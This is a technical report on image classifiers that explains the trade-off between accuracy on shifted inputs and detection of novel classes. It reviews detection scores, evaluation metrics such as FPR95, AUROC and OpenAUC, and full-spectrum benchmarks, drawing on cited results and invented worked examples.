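# The trade-off between accuracy on shifted inputs and detection of new classes

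## Two kinds of shift and what a classifier should do about each

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier learns its list from labelled photographs, and its training usually assumes that later images will come from the same source. This assumption fails in deployment when familiar objects appear in unfamiliar conditions or when objects appear that belong to no class on the list. A good classifier should still label the familiar objects correctly and should flag the new ones as unknown. Changes to a model that improve one of these abilities often weaken the other, which researchers describe as a trade-off between out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation and OOD detection.

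*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) uses driving as its example. Suppose engineers train a car's vision system on photographs from sunny days, and its classes include cars but not deer. The system should label another car "car" on a sunny road and also on a snowy one, where the car looks paler and has blurred edges, because the weather has not changed what the object is. If a deer walks into the road, every label the system can give is wrong, so it should reject the image, which in practice might mean alerting the driver and handing over control. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) uses a similar example that adds fog and replaces the deer with a bear.

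The sunny car is a clean input, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The snowy car is a shifted input, and the deer is a novel-class input.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for its correct label. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves the classes and the correct labels alone. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, puts this as two conditions:

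$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X).$$

The first condition means that the mix of images has changed. The second means that the rule connecting an image to its label has not changed, so it is fair to expect a correct answer. Standard examples include noise and blur, as well as larger changes, such as from handwritten to typed characters or from photographs to cartoons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also counts these larger changes as covariate shift.

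Semantic shift is the arrival of inputs from classes that were absent from the training labels. If $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{known}}$ is the list of training classes and $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{new}}$ is the set of classes the new inputs belong to, then the two sets have no member in common:

$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{new}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{known}} = \varnothing.$$

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) states the problem this way, and it is the standard setting for work on detection. Whether an input is novel depends on the classifier's list of classes, so a deer is a novel-class input for a vehicle classifier but an ordinary input for an animal classifier.

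*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that a change in which classes occur also changes the distribution of inputs, because new classes look different from old ones. But the inputs can also change without any new class, as when snow changes how cars look. A detector that reacts to any change in appearance will therefore catch the deer, but it will tend to flag the snowy car too. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing detectors rely heavily on appearance.

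The phrase "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers both kinds of shift, which causes confusion. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD relative to a reference distribution if, roughly, nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the reference has almost none. Its example is a photograph of a car compared with a dataset of animals. Taken literally, the definition would also cover snowy cars whenever the training set contains no snow. Yet the same paper treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is one of the training classes. In practice, then, whether an image counts as OOD for detection depends on its label rather than its appearance.

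OOD generalisation and OOD detection are therefore different tasks on different images. Generalisation means giving shifted inputs their correct labels. It is usually measured by shifted accuracy, the share of shifted inputs labelled correctly. Papers often call this "OOD accuracy", so a table can have one "OOD" column for accuracy on snowy cars and another for detection of deer. Detection means telling inputs from novel classes apart from inputs from known classes. Bai and colleagues explicitly count shifted inputs as known, and *COOkeD* (2025) does the same. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), however, argues for rejecting images whose shift has left the classification task ill-posed.

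### How a classifier produces a label and a detection score

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. The last layer but one holds a list of numbers called features, a compressed description of the image. The final layer turns the features into $K$ numbers called logits, one for each known class, which can be written $f_1(x), \ldots, f_K(x)$. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. To get something that looks like probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

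$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

These values always add up to one across the known classes. The network has no output for "none of these", so when given a deer, it must still divide the total among cars, trucks and the other known classes.

A detector added to the classifier computes a detection score $S(x)$ and accepts the input as a known class if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold. Otherwise, it rejects the input. (Some papers flip the sign, so that a high score means novel.) Engineers don't know in advance which new objects will appear, so they normally set the threshold using only known-class data, at a level that accepts, say, 95% of it. The detector then rejects about one clean input in twenty. The common metric FPR95 is the share of novel-class inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at this 95% threshold.

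The simplest detection score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x).$$

Using the top probability to detect new classes assumes that a network is less sure about something it has never seen. That probability is a poor direct measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But detection only requires digits to rank above noise, and a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

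Softmax also throws information away. It depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Take a classifier with three classes, and suppose one image gives logits of 10, 4 and 2 while another gives 5, −1 and −3. Both get a top probability of 99.7%, although the network responded much more strongly to the first image. The energy score keeps the overall level:

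$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

When one logit is far above the rest, the energy is close to minus that logit. The two images now have energies of about −10 and −5. Low energy indicates a familiar input, so the detection score is $S(x) = -E(x)$.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced this score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds, and showed it one CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a house number. The top probabilities were nearly identical, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of novel images, using energy instead of the top probability cut the average share wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images. Energy did no better on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with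 a thousand classes, when Zhang and colleagues tested both scores against the harder kind of novel class. The AUROC (the chance that a random known image outscores a random novel one) was 76.0% for maximum softmax probability and 75.9% for energy.

Distance scores use a network's features instead of its logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) computes the average feature vector of each training class and scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average. This distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that each class's features are normally distributed, because real features failed a statistical test for it. Its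 score is the distance from the new image to its $k$-th nearest training image, with $k$ set to 50 for CIFAR-10.

Maximum softmax probability measures doubt about which known label fits, and distance scores measure how unusual the features are, so none of these scores measures novelty itself. Li and colleagues give examples where each kind of score separates known from novel images poorly. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one known label may fit even though nothing about the image is new. On these photographs, scores built on the logits reached an AUROC of only around 60%, where 50% is chance. To test distance scores, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the new class. The dogs' features fell among the cats', and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of just under 54%.

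### Detectors that need training and detectors that do not

All the scores above can work as post-hoc detectors, meaning that an engineer can compute them from a trained classifier without retraining it. According to Krumpl and colleagues, these detectors are attractive because they are simple to deploy, don't change accuracy on clean inputs, and don't require anyone to guess beforehand what the novel inputs will look like.

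Other methods change the training itself. Some use only known-class data. Others add auxiliary outliers, which are images from outside the known classes, and train the network to make uncertain predictions on them or give them high energy. Liu and colleagues used energy both as a post-hoc score and as a training objective. For the latter, they fine-tuned the same kind of CIFAR-10 network to give known images low energy and images scraped from the web high energy. The average share of novel images wrongly accepted fell from 33% to about 3%.

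A post-hoc score computed only from the network's output cannot change the label a snowy car receives, so it cannot lower accuracy on shifted inputs. It can still cause the system to reject a snowy car that the classifier labelled correctly. Retraining changes the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network that determine both the label and the score, so it can also make the label wrong.

### Where the two aims pull apart

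To generalise well, a classifier should stay confident on unfamiliar inputs and keep its output unchanged, so the logits for a car in snow should look much like those for a car in sunshine. But to detect a new class, such as a deer, its output or features must change enough to cross the threshold. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the conflict in nearly these terms, saying that detection encourages high uncertainty on unseen data while generalisation requires predictions that stay confident under unforeseen shifts. Li and colleagues add that designers build in stability from the start. For example, convolutional networks respond the same way to a pattern wherever it sits in the image, and data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) teaches a network to ignore changes that do not affect the label.

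The two demands are logically compatible because they concern different inputs. A function would fully satisfy both if it gave every car a high "car" logit in any weather and gave every deer low logits for all classes. Bai and colleagues call the goals "seemingly conflicting", and Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that the trade-off is unnecessary.

The tension comes from training. In the driving example, the engineers have only sunny photographs, and they must train one network that will later handle both snow and deer. If they reward the network for steady output when appearance changes, that reward does not specify when a change of appearance becomes a change of object. If they reward it for low confidence on unfamiliar images, its confidence can also drop on snowy cars, which are unfamiliar too. Ordinary training on labels does not teach the distinction either. Li and colleagues give the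 example of a network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. It may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog happens to match the features that separate trucks from cars, because its training never required it to learn how dogs differ from trucks.

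## Measuring accuracy and detection together

To show that a change to a model trades one ability for the other, researchers have to measure both on the same model. Most papers report accuracy on clean inputs, accuracy on shifted inputs and one or more detection metrics. They calculate each one separately, often on different images, so even a full set may not show how the classifier and the detector work together.

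### The standard metrics

Clean accuracy is the counterpart of shifted accuracy for clean inputs. If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted label, Bai and colleagues in effect define them as

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{clean}}[\hat{y}(x) = y], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{shifted}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{shifted}}[\hat{y}(x) = y].$$

The detection score $S(x)$ appears in neither formula. An image therefore counts towards shifted accuracy even if the detector would reject it.

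With $\lambda_{95}$ for the 95% threshold, FPR95 is

$$\text{FPR95} = \Pr_{x\,\sim\,\text{novel}}[S(x) \geq \lambda_{95}], \qquad \text{where } \Pr_{x\,\sim\,\text{clean}}[S(x) \geq \lambda_{95}] = 0.95.$$

AUROC does not depend on any single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of novel inputs accepted as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a random known input outscores a random novel one. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) estimates it as the fraction of test pairs in which the known input scores higher, with a tie counting as half. If three known inputs score 9, 7 and 4 and two novel ones score 6 and 2, the known input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

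AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve. When novel inputs are the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are novel, and recall is the share of novel inputs that are flagged. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the proportion of novel inputs in the test set. A score that ranks inputs at random has an AUROC of 50% whatever the proportion, but its AUPR is about 10% when one input in ten is novel and about 50% when half are. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, also point out that very different curves can have the same area. Among algorithms from an online advertising contest, they found two with equal areas, one of which could reach 80% precision, while the other could not exceed 50% at any threshold.

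### Which group counts as positive

Papers differ on which group they call positive, so "false positive" can refer to opposite errors. Bai and colleagues treat known inputs as positive, so a false positive is a novel input, such as a deer, that the system accepts. Zhang and colleagues, in OpenOOD v1.5, treat novel inputs as positive, so a false positive is a known input, such as a car, that the system flags.

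AUROC is the same whether known or novel inputs are positive, as long as the sign of the score flips along with the labels, because a correctly ordered pair stays correctly ordered. FPR95 does change. With novel inputs as positive, the threshold flags 95% of novel inputs, and FPR95 is the share of known inputs that it also flags. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) makes shifted inputs positive, so its FPR95 is the share of clean inputs that a shift detector wrongly flags. The labels a paper describes do not always match its formula. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call known inputs negative, but their formula for FPR95 counts novel inputs that the detector accepts, as Bai and colleagues' formula does.

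The choice can matter a lot, as two hypothetical models show. Model A scores 90% of known inputs above every novel input and the other 10% below every novel input. Model B scores 20% of novel inputs above every known input and the other 80% below every known input.

| | AUROC | FPR95, known inputs positive | FPR95, novel inputs positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 100% |

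To accept 95% of known inputs, Model A needs a threshold within the scores of the bottom tenth of them, which is low enough to accept every novel input too. Model B can accept 95% of known inputs while accepting only the highest-scoring 20% of novel inputs. Model A has the better AUROC, but Model B has the better FPR95 in its usual sense, the share of novel inputs accepted at that threshold. If novel inputs are treated as the positive group instead, Model A has the better FPR95. The rest of this report uses the usual definition.

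Real results show milder reversals, in which one method has the better AUROC and the other has the better FPR95. Bai and colleagues tested two scores on one CIFAR-10 network, with photographs of house numbers as the novel inputs. Maximum softmax probability had the better AUROC, 91.9% against 91.0% for energy, but at the 95% threshold it accepted 48.5% of the house numbers, while energy accepted 35.6%. In a comparison by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, training a network to make uncertain predictions on auxiliary outliers gave an AUROC of 98.7% and an FPR95 of 6.6%. Training it to give them high energy gave an AUROC of 98.4% and an FPR95 of 3.6%. AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve, while FPR95 describes one point on it that depends heavily on the hardest known inputs. A system that will run near 95% acceptance should be judged mainly by FPR95.

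### What the usual pair of numbers hides

A paper can report good shifted accuracy and a good FPR95 without showing how often the system gives a useful answer on a shifted input. Suppose a test has 1,000 shifted inputs and 1,000 novel ones. The classifier labels 800 of the shifted inputs correctly. The detector, with its threshold set on clean inputs, accepts 600 of the shifted inputs, including 540 that the classifier labels correctly. It also accepts 200 of the novel inputs.

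| Shifted inputs | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 540 | 260 | 800 |
| Wrong label | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The paper would report 80% shifted accuracy and 20% FPR95. But only 54% of shifted inputs are both classified correctly and accepted by the detector, which rejects the other 260 correct answers. Readers can't work this out from the two reported numbers, because FPR95 fixes the share of clean inputs accepted at 95% but doesn't limit how many shifted inputs the detector rejects. Even if they also knew that the detector accepts 60% of shifted inputs, they could only work out that between 40% and 60% are both correct and accepted.

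*OpenAUC* (2022) makes the same criticism of reporting accuracy and AUROC side by side. If the classifier labels a known input correctly but the detector rejects it, the input still counts as correct in the accuracy, although the system as a whole got it wrong. The paper discusses known inputs in general, but the problem is worse for shifted ones, which detectors reject more often.

### Reading a plot of accuracy against detection

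Researchers often plot each model as a point, with shifted accuracy on one axis and FPR95 on the other. Zhang, Feng and colleagues plot shifted error instead of accuracy, so the best models are in the corner where both numbers are low. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The models that no other model dominates form the frontier. Switching from one model on the frontier to another improves one measure but worsens the other, while switching to a model that dominates the current one worsens neither.

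The same researchers tested both accuracy on shifted inputs and detection of new classes. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier to give auxiliary outliers high energy, and varied the weight of that goal in training. The shifted inputs were CIFAR-10 images with added noise.

| Weight on the detection goal | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 20.6% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% | 13.5% |
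| 0.01 | 83.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.1 | 75.6% | 6.1% |

The smallest weight improved detection without visibly reducing accuracy, so it is better than a weight of zero. Beyond that, every gain in detection came with a loss of accuracy, and the losses grew. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered FPR95 by two points and accuracy by eight. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to mistake a deer for a car, compared with mislabelling a car in the snow. Plotting the results can't settle that, but it can rule out settings that are worse on both measures. For example, one setting of Bai and colleagues' own method gave 84.7% shifted accuracy with an FPR95 of 10.9%, and a stricter setting gave 84.6% with 19.0%, so there is no reason to pick the stricter one.

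The heaviest weight looks best if we read only the FPR95 column, and the detection goal looks useless or harmful if we read only the accuracy column. Clean accuracy is a poor substitute for shifted accuracy here. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' main comparison, fine-tuning with energy left clean accuracy at 96.1% while shifted accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0%.

A sweep like this is also better evidence of a trade-off than a comparison of unrelated methods. Two published methods may differ in training data, network size and length of training, and any of these could explain why one is more accurate and the other detects new classes better. When researchers change only one setting and the two metrics move in opposite directions, that setting is the likely cause.

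On such a plot, all post-hoc detectors on one network have the same accuracy. Bai and colleagues tested six on a network with 75.05% accuracy on shifted inputs, and their FPR95 on house numbers ranged from 12.9% to 48.5%. The six may also reject very different numbers of correctly labelled shifted inputs, but neither axis measures this, so the plot can hide a trade-off in choosing among them.

### Where to set the threshold

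So far the threshold has come from clean inputs alone, as in Bai and colleagues' work. A detector can then reject every snowy car and still have an excellent FPR95. Full-spectrum evaluation, which *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced and Zhang and colleagues adopted in OpenOOD v1.5, pools clean and shifted inputs and counts them all as known. Shifted inputs tend to score lower than clean ones, so the threshold must be lower for 95% of the pool to pass, and more novel inputs pass too. This raises the same model's FPR95, and current detectors do much worse on this kind of test.

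Adding 1,000 clean inputs to the invented test shows the effect. The detector accepts 950 of them, which brings its total to 1,550 of 2,000 known inputs, or 77.5%. To reach 95%, the threshold must be lowered until 350 more pass. If another 250 novel inputs also pass at that threshold, the reported FPR95 rises from 20% to 45%.

Pooling does not guarantee that 95% of shifted inputs pass, because the guarantee covers only the pool. If shifted inputs make up a tenth of the pool, the detector can reject half of them and still meet the target, provided it accepts every clean input. The result therefore depends on the mix that the benchmark's designers chose. For AUROC the dependence is simple. If a share $w$ of the known pool is shifted, then

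$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{shifted vs novel}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{clean vs novel}}.$$

A paper that reports the two parts separately tells its readers more than one that reports only the average.

Pooling also assumes that a good system should accept every shifted input, which *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* disputes. The artefacts in its experiments substantially reduce classification accuracy, yet a pooled threshold would count rejecting these images as an error. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates two goals. A system meant to detect new classes should accept every shifted input, while one meant to detect failures should accept only the shifted inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

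Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue for the second goal, that the detector should accept whatever the classifier labels correctly and reject everything else, including clean inputs that the classifier mislabels. They point out that accepting all shifted inputs makes sense only if the classifier labels all of them correctly, and rejecting all of them only if it labels none correctly. Their threshold accepts 95% of the *correctly labelled* clean inputs. Mislabelled inputs usually have lower scores, so this threshold can be higher than the usual one and reject more novel inputs without losing more correct answers.

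This seems closer to what a user wants, but it makes models harder to compare because the inputs the detector should accept now depend on the classifier. Retraining the classifier therefore changes the detector's task as well as its score. Measuring this way can also change which detector looks best. Averly and Chao found that maximum softmax probability often beat newer scores at detecting misclassified images, both clean and shifted.

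An engineer may realistically have only clean images when setting the threshold. A test can reasonably set the threshold the same way, as long as it also reports how many shifted inputs pass.

### Joint measures

Several researchers have tried to combine accuracy and detection in one curve or number. Dhamija and colleagues proposed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. For each threshold, it plots the share of novel inputs accepted against the correct classification rate, which is the share of known inputs that are both correctly labelled and accepted:

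$$\text{CCR}(\lambda) = \Pr_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{known}}[\hat{y}(x) = y \ \text{and}\ S(x) \geq \lambda].$$

At the lowest threshold the detector accepts every input, so the curve ends at ordinary accuracy. Stricter thresholds accept fewer novel inputs but also lower the correct classification rate. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier tested against unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the rate was 51% when the system accepted 10% of novel inputs, 23% when it accepted 1%, and 7% when it accepted 0.1%. Dhamija and colleagues used clean images as the known group, but the same formula works for shifted ones. In the invented test, the curve for shifted inputs would end at 80% and would be at 54% when the system accepts 20% of novel inputs.

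The area under this curve would give a single number, but the area isn't always available. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports that some methods give so many inputs a top probability of 1, to any reasonable precision, that no threshold yields a low false positive rate and the curve stops partway.

*OpenAUC* avoids the assumptions behind the original curve and rewrites the area in terms of pairs. Its measure is the probability that a random known input gets the right label *and* outscores a random novel input:

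$$\text{OpenAUC} = \Pr[\hat{y}(x_{\text{known}}) = y_{\text{known}} \ \text{and}\ S(x_{\text{known}}) > S(x_{\text{novel}})].$$

OpenAUC differs from the product of accuracy and AUROC. If both are 80%, the product is always 64%, but OpenAUC can be anything from 60% to 80%. It is highest when the inputs that the detector ranks too low are the ones the classifier gets wrong. The paper proves that for any imperfect model there is another with the same sum or product of accuracy and AUROC that does worse at the combined task. A known input that the classifier mislabels scores zero whatever the detector does, so rejecting it does not raise OpenAUC.

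Other measures do give that credit. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) proposes outlier-aware accuracy for studying the trade-off between detection and generalisation. It counts accepted inputs with correct labels, plus rejected shifted or novel inputs that the classifier would have mislabelled, and divides by the size of the test set. Averly and Chao use an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to measure how well a detector sorts correctly labelled shifted inputs from mislabelled ones. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, calculate F1 over known and novel inputs together, where a success is a known input that is correctly labelled and accepted. On the shifted and novel inputs of the invented test, with the same inputs accepted throughout, these measures give quite different results:

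| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classification rate (Dhamija and colleagues) | 540 of 1,000 | 54% |
| F1 on known and novel inputs (Li, Sha and colleagues) | precision 540/800, recall 540/1,000 | 60% |
| Outlier-aware accuracy (*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*) | (540 + 140 + 800) of 2,000 | 74% |
| F1 on shifted inputs (Averly and Chao) | precision 540/600, recall 540/800 | 77% |

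Outlier-aware accuracy is high here mostly because the detector rejects 800 novel inputs, and it would change if the test had fewer of them. The paper also averages this accuracy over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. On that average, ordinary training scored 0.661 with maximum softmax probability, and training with auxiliary outliers from a large photo collection scored 0.623. The F1 score on known and novel inputs counts accepting a deer and accepting a mislabelled car as the same mistake. *OpenAUC* objects to F-scores for roughly this reason, since a system can make up for accepting every novel input by rejecting more of its own errors. This flaw is serious for a driver who must know when an animal is on the road, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know how many of the accepted answers are right.

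Li, Sha and colleagues also use two scores, each with its own threshold. An input must pass one test for belonging to a known class and another for having a trustworthy label. Their DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can achieve. They also define DS-AURC, which extends the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes the usual way to compute AURC, which is to sort the inputs from most to least trusted, compute the error rate among the first $k$, and average over all $k$. Lower values are better, so a model does well if it makes few errors and ranks them as its least trusted predictions. DS-AURC also counts accepting a novel input as an error.

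Li, Sha and colleagues give an example in which separate metrics rank two networks differently. They trained one CIFAR-100 network normally and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network had slightly better clean accuracy and was better at detecting handwritten digits, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The normally trained network did better on both joint measures. However, the result depends on the detection score. Across their four easier novel datasets, normal training had a DS-F1 of 57.1 and CutMix 55.9 with the detection score used in that example, but with nearest-neighbour distance normal training had 58.3 and CutMix 59.8.

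DS-F1 also overstates performance, because it uses the test data to pick the thresholds. In one check, the researchers chose thresholds with one set of novel images and tested them on another. F1 was 26.0, compared with 31.9 when they chose the thresholds on the test set. With thresholds chosen in advance, using two scores gained only 1.1 points over the better single score. These tests used clean and novel inputs but no shifted ones, so they don't show whether two thresholds would keep the correct answers that a detector rejects on snowy images.

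## Why detectors reject familiar objects in an unfamiliar style

A detection score is a single number, and many kinds of change to an image can lower it. Suppose the vehicle classifier gives a car in sunshine logits of 10, 4 and 2 for "car", "truck" and "bus". Snow weakens some of the features the network relies on, and the same car in winter gets 6, 3 and 2. The logit for "car" is still the largest, so the label is still right, but the detection score, here the negative energy, falls from 10.0 to 6.1. If the engineers set the threshold at 7 because 95% of sunny images score above that, the detector rejects the car.

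If the threshold were lowered to 6, the detector would accept the snowy car, but it might also accept the deer. If the deer gets logits of 6.5, 5 and 3, its score is 6.7, which is higher than the snowy car's, so no threshold can accept the car and reject the deer. Maximum softmax probability happens to rank these two correctly, at 94% for the car and 80% for the deer, because the car's top logit is further above the others. Distance scores can fail in a similar way to energy if snow moves the car's features further from the training images than the deer's.

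### A near-perfect digit detector that rejected house numbers

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows how badly detectors can do on familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. The researchers trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested each detector in two ways. In the classic test, the known inputs were 10,000 further MNIST digits. The full-spectrum test added 9,298 digits from scanned mail and 26,032 photographs of house numbers, which the detector also had to accept. The house numbers count as known here because they show the digits 0 to 9, though work on CIFAR-10 networks uses the same photographs as novel inputs. The table gives each detector's FPR95 on two of the novel datasets, one of letters and one of clothing, which have backgrounds much like MNIST's.

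| Score | Letters, classic test | Letters, full-spectrum test | Clothing, classic test | Clothing, full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 43.1% | 100.0% | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 1.8% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 44.1% | 78.8% | 1.1% | 94.7% |

Energy's AUROC on the letters fell from 99.7% to 25.5%, far below chance. Shifted digits make up 78% of the pooled known inputs. If the same network produced both results, the pooling formula from the previous section gives an AUROC between 4% and 5% for shifted digits against letters. Energy would then score a random letter as more familiar than a random shifted digit about 95% of the time.

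The researchers also built a score that uses almost nothing except style. The first layer of the network turns an image into $C$ grids of numbers, called channels, each with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. They kept only the mean and standard deviation of each channel:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} (z_{c,h,w} - \mu_c)^2}.$$

Averaging over the whole grid removes most of the information about shape but keeps properties such as contrast and texture. The researchers fitted a probability model to these statistics on the training digits, then scored each new image by how probable its statistics were. On the classic test, this score had a lower FPR95 than any of the others. It wrongly accepted 0.8% of the letters, 0.02% of a set of texture photographs, and none of the clothing or of three collections of ordinary photographs.

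A detector can therefore pass the classic MNIST test just by detecting that an image comes from a different dataset, so a high result is poor evidence that it can recognise new classes. The style score's result doesn't prove that energy worked this way, since a score that used only information about classes might do equally well. The full-spectrum test supplies the missing evidence, because energy flagged familiar digits as new once their style changed.

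MNIST is an extreme case, because its images are so uniform that almost anything else looks different. The drop is smaller for CIFAR-10. When the researchers counted noisy CIFAR-10 images and matching ImageNet photographs as known, the AUROC on similar-looking novel classes was 71.6% for maximum softmax probability and 65.9% for energy. Zhang and colleagues got 88.0% and 87.6% with the same type of network and novel images from the same two datasets, but without shifted inputs.

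In a third benchmark, the network learned to identify COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source. The detector then had to accept chest X-rays from two other sources and reject CT scans and X-rays of bones. Energy had an AUROC of 13.1% on the CT scans. The paper gives no classic result for this benchmark, so the change of source may not be the only cause of the failure.

The same researchers proposed a score called SEM that tries to cancel out style. It assumes that the features an image produces split into a part that depends on its class and an independent part that depends on its style. If so, subtracting the style score from a score for the full features leaves only the part about class:

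$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(\text{features of } x) - \log p(\text{style statistics of } x).$$

On the full-spectrum test, SEM wrongly accepted 10.9% of the letters, while maximum softmax probability and energy accepted practically all of them. But SEM discards information about style, which is useful because new objects often look different. On the classic test, SEM accepted 40.1% of the clothing and 90.7% of the textures, while energy accepted less than 1% of either.

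The subtraction also accounts for less of the improvement than the idea suggests. On the letters and clothing, the score for the full features alone had an AUROC of 87.3%, and subtracting the style score raised it to 88.5%. The subtraction helped more on the photographs and textures, where it raised AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%. SEM also benefited from extra fine-tuning designed for it, without which its AUROC was 83.0% on the letters and clothing and 56.7% on the photographs and textures.

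### The same test on ImageNet

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a standard ImageNet classifier. They divided the novel datasets into "near" ones, which are hard to tell from the known classes, and "far" ones, which are easier. For the full-spectrum test, they added shifted images from sets such as ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. With these images added, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on the near datasets.

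| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |

SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. GradNorm measures how much the last layer's weights would change if training pushed the softmax output towards or away from equal probabilities. MOS, which trains the classifier with classes arranged in groups, had the smallest drop on near classes, with its AUROC falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

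The ranking of these four methods reverses between the two tests. Maximum softmax probability is the best of them on near classes when only clean images count as known, but the worst when shifted images count too. Some of the gaps are under one point and each result comes from a single network, so the exact order may not replicate. Still, the standard results alone would not have shown someone choosing a detector that MOS copes better with shifted images.

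Zhang and colleagues also tested whether data augmentation helps. The accuracy column below covers clean and shifted images together, and the other columns give full-spectrum AUROC.

| Training | Accuracy | SHE, near | SHE, far | GradNorm, far | Maximum softmax probability, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.4% | 61.2% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 72.3% |
| AugMix | 57.5% | 69.7% | 83.1% | 81.3% | 74.6% |
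| RandAugment | 55.6% | 64.4% | 76.7% | 76.1% | 72.1% |
| PixMix | 57.3% | 65.0% | 77.0% | 70.0% | 73.5% |

AugMix, which blends each training image with altered copies of itself, improved accuracy and also gave SHE its best result on near classes. This is evidence that the trade-off can be avoided. The researchers suggest that more varied training images lead the network to rely on features that belong to the class rather than incidental patterns, which novel images can also contain.

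PixMix, which mixes pairs of images, is harder to interpret. It raised accuracy by about three points, but the far-class AUROC fell by more than 13 points with GradNorm and rose by about one point with maximum softmax probability. Someone who measured detection with GradNorm would report a severe trade-off, while someone who used maximum softmax probability on the same two networks would report none. The researchers leave the reasons for the poor far-class results to future work. (They also tried CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, which was better on far classes but not clearly better on near ones.)

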